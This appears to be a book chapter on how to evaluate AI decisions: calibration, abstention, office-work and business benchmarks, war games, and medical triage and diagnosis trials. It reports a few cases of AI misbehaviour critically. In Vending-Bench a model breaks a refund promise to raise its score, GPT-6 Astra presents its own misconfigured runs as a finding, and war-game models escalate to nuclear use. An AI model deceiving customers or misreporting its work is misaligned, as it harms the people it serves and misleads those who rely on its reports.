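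The standards for choosing a career are fuzzy, because people may never agree on whether someone chose correctly. A professor's grades are similar. Nobody can count how many were right, but a colleague can read the comments on an essay and judge whether they support a B. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzier. Most decisions have clearer standards than the career example and fuzzier ones than the horse example.

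Moor warned that a program with generally good results may contain hidden bugs. He therefore wanted a long record from varied situations, and didn't think one victory over a checkers champion established that Samuel's program was good.

Video games give current models that kind of record. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game about building a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%. Because a decade of advice about the game is online, the researchers also tested models on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting,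 compared with about 95% for top players. Top players set a high standard, and a casual player might well win less often than Astra.

Moor's example of fuzzy standards was MYCIN, the program that advised on antibiotics. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with five medical school specialists on cases of meningitis, without telling the evaluators which recommendations came from the program. The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and between 42.5% and 62.5% of the specialists'. When experts disagree this much, a score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

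An answer can also be correct and still be poor advice. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work test from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence condition for a large tax exemption on either date. But it didn't mention that she would lose the exemption at the end of August 2027, because she must have lived in the flat for two of the five years before the sale. Someone who marks the answer only against Anna's question would pass it, but a tax adviser probably wouldn't, because home sales often fall through and a delay could push hers past the deadline.

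### Why accuracy is not enough

Moor's horse example is less clear than it looks, because to judge a record of right and wrong decisions, we also need to know what each kind of success and failure is worth. Suppose one bettor always backs favourites, which win 60% of the time and pay a profit of 50 cents on a $1 bet. On average she loses 10 cents per bet (0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $1). Another bettor backs outsiders that win only 20% of the time but pay a profit of $6. She makes an average of 40 cents per bet (0.2 × $6 − 0.8 × $1), even though she is right only a third as often.

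The same problem arises in any screening task. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people have a disease, and that a missed case does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the same ratio as in the loan example.

| System | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 |
| Catches every ill person | 0 | 100 | 90% | 100 |
| Catches half of the ill people | 50 | 0 | 95% | 450 |
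| Calls everyone ill | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

The system that calls everyone healthy is right about the 900 healthy people, so it is 90% accurate without examining anyone. The system that catches every ill person is also wrong about 100 people, but its mistakes cost a ninth as much. In the table, the most accurate system's mistakes cost more than four times as much in total as those of the lowest-cost system.

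Calling everyone ill and calling everyone healthy lead to the same expected loss, although the first is 10% accurate and the second 90%. With the two kinds of error weighted as they are here, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 10% risk, the point at which raising one and not raising one have equal expected loss. A system with no information about individuals must assign each of them exactly that risk.

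The ranking depends on the costs. If a false alarm led to a dangerous operation and cost 20 units, the system that catches everyone would cost 2,000, and calling everyone healthy would be better. A buyer can't work this out if the developer reports only the accuracy. The numbers of misses and false alarms would be enough, because each buyer could then apply her own costs.

### Calibration and abstention

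A decision-maker needs good probabilities to weigh the possible consequences of a choice properly. Someone is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, she is overconfident about rain.

Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when the rest of the reasoning is correct. Suppose a builder earns $1,000 if he finishes a job on time and loses $3,000 if he doesn't. He should take the job if his chance of finishing on time is above 75%. A builder who believes his chance is 90% would rationally take the job, but if it is really 60%, he would lose an average of $600 per job.

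Calibration isn't enough either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't. Researchers call this discrimination and often measure it by AUROC, as in the experiments with probes.

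Abstaining means declining to decide, for example by answering "I don't know" or passing a case to a person. It makes sense when the chance of a serious mistake is too high. If a right answer earns g, a wrong one loses l and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above l / (g + l). The reasoning is the same as for the loan threshold.

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer when it is more likely than not to be right. If the harm is nine times as great as the good, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

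In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that language models learn to bluff partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that admits ignorance. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, instead subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on it, seven points above the previous leader.

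A model could score 40 by answering everything and getting 70% right, or by answering only half the questions and getting 45% of all questions right and 5% wrong. If wrong answers did nine times as much harm and were penalized accordingly, the first model would score −200 and the second 0. So even a test that rewards abstention weights wrong answers against right ones in a particular ratio, and a hospital or a bank may need a different one.

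### Whether models know what they can do

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict which tasks they will fail. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but newer Llama and GPT models weren't.

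In another experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each model played a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1, and the model learned the result of each job before the next offer. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every job. A contractor that always knew which jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer.

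GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts despite its losses, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half and making money. It had become choosier, which is enough to raise profits, but no better at telling which jobs it could do. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 jobs, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates most highly, and can do 35 of those, it makes $20 without any improvement in its ratings.

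All the models remained overconfident to the end, even those that had failed half the time. But their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, since each model accepted jobs when its estimate was above a fairly steady threshold and declined them otherwise. So the bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates, as with the builder. In the medical scenarios from the experiments on consistent preferences, by contrast, models often acted against their own probabilities. The prompt in the contract experiment asked for the probability and the decision together, which may have made it easier for the models to keep the two consistent.

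Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to calculate how much the models disliked losing money. At its threshold, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining. If w is the money it has made so far, u is its utility and p is the threshold,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

We can set the utility of having $0 to 0 and of having $1 to 1. If a model with no profit so far accepts only jobs that it is at least 70% sure of, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. For that model, losing a dollar is more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. Every model was risk-averse by this measure.

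That conclusion is less certain than the finding of overconfidence. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to be more careful after failures, so a model that accepts only contracts it rates at least 70% likely to succeed may be following those instructions. It may also have learned to discount its own estimates, which would be sensible, since they were too high. As with the doctor who treats a suspected infection, the choices alone don't show whether the model is being cautious about losses or doubts the probabilities.

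The researchers expected models to judge their chances better as they got further into a task, so they also tested this on 499 longer programming tasks, each with up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Models that reasoned at length estimated their chances no better than the others.

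These experiments had no human participants. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues that found models predicted their own success on trivia and drawings about as well as people did, or better, but this may not hold for programming. In the experiments with short problems, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate. For the contracts, they used only jobs that all the original models could do or that none of them could, which leaves out the borderline jobs where self-knowledge would be most useful.

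Every model in the study now has successors, so the exact figures are out of date. Newer models may still be poor at learning from their mistakes. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported little evidence that models improved with experience when they played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. This fits the contract experiment fairly well, since becoming choosier about jobs is much easier than becoming better at them.

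### Professional work

Much office work has fuzzy standards, so someone has to read and judge it. Epoch AI evaluated models this way on tasks its own staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt with no human help.

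Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand, using a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models met many of the easier requirements but failed harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research questions but struggled to design experiments to answer them.

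A small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other language models shows why process matters. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher would have checked the settings first, but a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed the finding.

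In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models fully met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference is a problem when a model is meant to check its own decisions, because a model that can't recognise the better of two reports has no good reason to revise the worse one.

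The test compares the models with a standard that people set, not with people who did the same tasks under the same conditions. Some employees might fall short of 100% too, especially with one attempt and nobody to ask. The test also covers only one small organisation, Epoch, whose staff wrote the requirements and judged the results. It is good evidence about whether these models could replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence about whether they could replace other workers, such as accountants.

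The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems' work with work that professionals were paid for on the same freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI system's version at least as good. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best system succeeded on 2.5% when the test came out in 2025, so the top rate rose about sixfold in less than a year. Newer models have probably passed 15.8% by now.

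A model can meet most requirements on one test while a closely related model fails most projects on another, partly because the kinds of work differ and partly because the tests count success differently. A task with ten requirements is finished only when the work meets all ten. If a model meets each requirement 88% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰).

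EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes a test of sales work that shows almost exactly this pattern. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 tasks. Most leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, and ten models never completed one. Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, so its choice of tasks deserves some suspicion, but the gap between the two figures is what we should expect. A manager who corrects drafts can get a lot out of a model that is 88% right, but if nobody will check the work, the full-completion rate is the relevant figure.

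Models already meet the standard on a few tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that task.

### Running a business

Running a shop involves many small decisions that affect each other over months. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, built a simulation of this called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In the original version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried the same task finished with $844.

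That was one person playing once, so it doesn't show that the model was better than people at running vending machines. The model's results also varied widely between runs. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with less than it started with. Models in the bad runs typically got something wrong, such as when a delivery would arrive, and never recovered. An owner with one shop can't average over several runs, so the worst case may matter more to her than the average.

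Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Both results were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make, though models have improved quickly on this test and these results are already several generations old.

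The final balance is a clear standard, but it misses some of what makes business decisions good. The instructions told the models to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted. Not paying raised its score slightly. In a real shop, breaking that promise might lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, and it would be wrong even if the customer never noticed.

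Real shops are messier than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the shop mostly stopped losing money. But the researchers had also given the model better tools and made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a price, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. There was also no shop run by a human for comparison.

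By 2026, Andon Labs had let a version of Claude manage human employees in a San Francisco shop. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a report in *Time*, says that Claude fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many managers would have made the same decision, but most would have made it sooner. Claude was slow to act because the employee handbook had disappeared from its working memory. Judging the lateness was easy, but keeping the relevant facts available for weeks was hard. A test that gave the model the handbook and the attendance record and asked what to do would have missed this problem.

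### War games

Decisions in an international crisis are hard to grade because such crises are rare and can't be rerun, so researchers use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint and then attack.

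In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models could make concessions or surrender, but none ever did, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

The study had no human players, so it can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. People in war games also take risks they might not take if real cities were at stake. The models may have treated the scenario as fiction, in which crises tend to get worse, or as a contest they were supposed to win. If so, a model's use of nuclear weapons in the game is a poor guide to what it would recommend to a real government. It would still be worrying if a model also treated a question from an official exploring real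 options as a game.

Max Lamparth and colleagues did include people in a 2024 study, which compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models that simulated such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often chose the same actions as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. They also behaved much the same whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The study used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, so current models may not differ from experts in the same ways.

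Language models' attitude to risk seems to depend on the situation. In the contract experiment every model was averse to risk, while in Payne's games the models ran enormous risks. Payne's earlier experiments also found that changing the story around a gamble could reverse which option a model preferred. An organisation that wants to know how a model will handle risk would do better to test it on the decisions it will face, with the instructions it will have.

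Even a perfect record of the games wouldn't settle whether the models played well. A leader who never concedes may win more territory on average but cause a catastrophe once in fifty games, and whether that is good play depends on how bad we think the catastrophe is. When standards are fuzzy, Moor advises looking at the justifications. Payne's models wrote a lot about deterrence and credibility, and much of it would sound sensible to an expert. A test similar to the penicillin allergy one, with a rival's threat made clearly empty in half of the games, could show whether those considerations determined the moves.

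## Tests of AI decisions in medicine

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite results on how well language models make medical decisions, but they tested different tasks. In February, *Nature Medicine* published a test in which OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of emergencies about half the time. In April, *Science* published a study in which an older OpenAI model did better than doctors.

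Diagnosis means working out what is wrong with a patient. Triage means deciding how urgently the patient needs care, and management means deciding what to do next, such as which test to order or which drug to prescribe. Only triage and management are choices of action. A nurse can be right to send a man with chest pain to hospital before anyone knows the cause, and a doctor can name the right disease and still prescribe the wrong drug.

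A model can also recognise a condition but misjudge its urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot the case of a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In some runs it recognised the condition but called it early or mild and told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when he needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

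### Diagnosing patients from their records

In the most realistic experiment in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 people who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, in any position.

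| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

Using the records available when patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better doctor. Using those available at admission, its lead was only two patients, which could easily be chance. The later records also included the treating doctors' own assessments, which would have helped anyone reading them a good deal.

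The experiment is a fair comparison of how well a model and a doctor can diagnose from the same text, but it is less informative about emergency medicine. The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The hospital had also admitted every patient in the sample, so the experiment couldn't show whether o1 would recognise who was well enough to go home. These details come from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that *Science* published without "superhuman" in its title.

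Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to the press release's claim that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". The task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

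The score also doesn't reflect how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to miss indigestion. In a separate test on teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each list. The preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, but this wasn't significantly more than doctors included.

The preview version also attempted 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and its top suggestion was correct in 52%. These cases are hard, but each has a known answer, and a doctor has already selected the relevant facts and written them up, whereas real patients leave things out and mention things that don't matter.

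In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at the final diagnosis and management. This is compatible with the Boston result, because Rao and colleagues compared the models' performance on different tasks, while Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors on the same task.

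### Choosing what to do next

In the *Science* study, the preview version of o1 also answered questions about management, or what to do next, in five written cases. Doctors graded the answers with a scoring guide that experts had helped to develop. The model's median score was 89%. GPT-4 had scored 42% on the same cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 41%, and doctors with only their usual resources, such as reference works and internet searches, 34%.

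The gap of 55 percentage points is easier to understand in light of the scoring. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd points out that most questions award points for each correct item and deduct nothing for unnecessary ones. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, offers 19 points across 22 items. An abdominal scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food.

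Suppose a doctor names the six most useful steps and gets 6 points. A model that lists thirty steps, ten of them useless, might get 17. The scoring guide doesn't deduct points for useless steps, although unnecessary tests cost money, take time and sometimes injure people. So the score is evidence that o1 thinks of more of the right steps, but weaker evidence that it would choose a better plan.

The length of the answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and its score was less than half of o1's. Another weakness in the comparison between o1 and the doctors is that the doctors' scores came from an earlier study with different graders.

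Ethan Goh and colleagues published that earlier study, a randomized trial, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave the five cases to 92 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 on its own did about as well as the doctors who used it.

Wei Xing, an expert who commented for the Science Media Centre, thought this similarity might mean that doctors were deferring to the model. That is possible, but two groups can have the same average score while giving different answers. The doctors may also have done better partly because using GPT-4 made them spend longer on each case. Researchers could check for deference by giving some doctors wrong answers from the model without warning them, as in the experiments on reviewing AI advice.

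In an earlier trial of 50 doctors by Goh's team, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to diagnosis. Doctors with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done much better if they had copied its answers. Whether doctors rely on a model too much or too little therefore seems to vary with the task.

### Judging how urgent a case is

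Ramaswamy and colleagues tested triage. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only the symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether it included a misleading opinion about the symptoms, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. That made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

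- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor within weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

Three doctors set the correct answers. The chatbot chose too low a level of care in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, the widely reported 52%, an error researchers call under-triage. It also chose too high a level in 65% of responses to cases that needed only home care, though it never sent those cases to the emergency department.

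The 64 emergency responses came from only four written cases, which covered two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged the ketoacidosis case in 5 of 32 responses. It under-triaged the other, a man with asthma who had used his inhaler four times without relief, in 28 of 32. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%.

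Neither figure measures how often the chatbot would fail in real emergencies, because the cases weren't chosen to match how often each kind of emergency occurs. But the chatbot consistently handled one serious condition badly in these tests, which is a good reason for OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the chatbot was built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company improved the chatbot's safety. The test did prevent such conversations, since the prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

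Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format caused the errors. They gave six newer general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the basic version of the same 60 cases. They varied whether the message used the original wording or sounded more like a patient, and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. Other language models then converted the free answers into letters. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

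| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 21% |

Free answers produced more errors than forced letter choices, which suggests that forcing a letter did not cause the errors. The researchers had found the opposite in an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers. They at first concluded that the format caused the failures, but have since withdrawn that claim in its general form.

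The free answers explain much of the 50%. Every one counted as an error had been converted to C, but the models typically told the patient to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The four-letter scale has no level for "today" or for advice that depends on a measurement.

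The correct answer to the asthma case is also less certain than the score suggests, which makes the standard fuzzier, in Moor's terms. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought no experienced clinician would delay sending the man to the emergency department, but a doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that he had to go immediately.

This replication weakens the case that the 52% is a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health does better, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region. In one of the most worrying results from the original study, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't make someone less suicidal, and the format can't explain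 the difference because the prompt required a letter both times.

Tests of other conditions and models have also found under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence each time. They stated high confidence in 96% of all their answers, so a user couldn't have used stated confidence to tell good advice from bad.

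These figures don't show whether people would have done better. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares two models with nurses, and counts an assessment as correct if it matches a doctor's. ChatGPT 4o matched the doctors for 76% of the children, nurses for 53% and Grok 3 for 47%. A hospital that saw only ChatGPT 4o's 24% error rate might reject it in favour of something worse. But this measure treats the doctors' judgment as correct, so it can't detect their mistakes, and some of the nurses' apparent errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

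### When members of the public ask the model

Advice to check your blood sugar and go to hospital if it's high is useful only if you check it. A test of the model's answer can't show whether people will do that, so researchers also need to study what people do with the advice.

Andrew Bean and colleagues did this in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read a medical scenario, then said what might be wrong and what they would do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

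The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and the right course of action about 56% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and the right action less than 45% of the time. People who didn't use a chatbot did no worse on either measure.

Some of the loss happened because people left out important symptoms, and some because they didn't choose the right suggestion from those the model made. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

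The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with a terrible headache may describe it better than someone who has read about one. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study still weakens OpenAI's reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues. OpenAI is right that a conversation differs from a single prompt, but conversations made the results worse in this study. To find out whether this is still true, Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before giving advice. This test would show whether the model asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened person would answer them accurately.

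### Trials with real patients

In Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri examined a baby and heard an unusual sound in his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Clinical officers, who train for three years and complete an internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. She credited AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work. One case can't show whether the tool helps patients on average, but Penda Health, which owns it, has taken part in two large studies of it.

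AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types notes, but the clinician still makes every decision. If it finds nothing wrong, it shows a green tick. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore, and a serious one produces a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to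 chance.

The randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, came out in June 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. This sounds impossible, but it can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as they were here. Take two invented clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

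| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The tool did better in each clinic but worse overall because more of its patients came from the clinic where treatment failed more often. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is uncertain. The data fit anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures. A large effect is unlikely, though, because the researchers estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

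Experts who reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this result in its headline, though it would have been equally accurate to put there that the tool made no clear difference to patients' health.

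There are several possible reasons why records improved but health did not clearly improve. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and with only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, there was little room to improve. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care, since it reads what clinicians write and prompts them to write more. There is some evidence for this last explanation, as clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or to diagnose malnutrition in children. They prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

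Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% completely and 57% in part, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. In most of the experiments on reviewing AI advice, people were too ready to follow wrong advice, but these clinicians often failed to follow good advice, perhaps because following an alert meant accepting criticism of a choice they had already made and might already have explained to the patient. In earlier testing, Penda had found that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on what they had told a patient.

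### What each kind of test can support

The studies differ in who or what they compare and in whether anyone acts on the model's output. The table gives the strongest claim each design can support.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | A model and doctors reading the same records | The model finds the diagnosis from text at least as often as these doctors |
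| Brodeur and colleagues, management cases | A model's answers and doctors' earlier answers | The model lists more of the steps that experts wanted |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | A chatbot's letters and doctors' standard | The chatbot gives unsafe answers to particular cases with this prompt |
| Goh and colleagues | Doctors with and without GPT-4, on written cases | Access to GPT-4 changes what doctors say they would do |
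| Bean and colleagues | People with and without a chatbot, on written scenarios | Access to a chatbot does or doesn't help people choose what to do |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians with and without a tool, treating real patients | The tool, as these clinics used it, does or doesn't improve patients' health |

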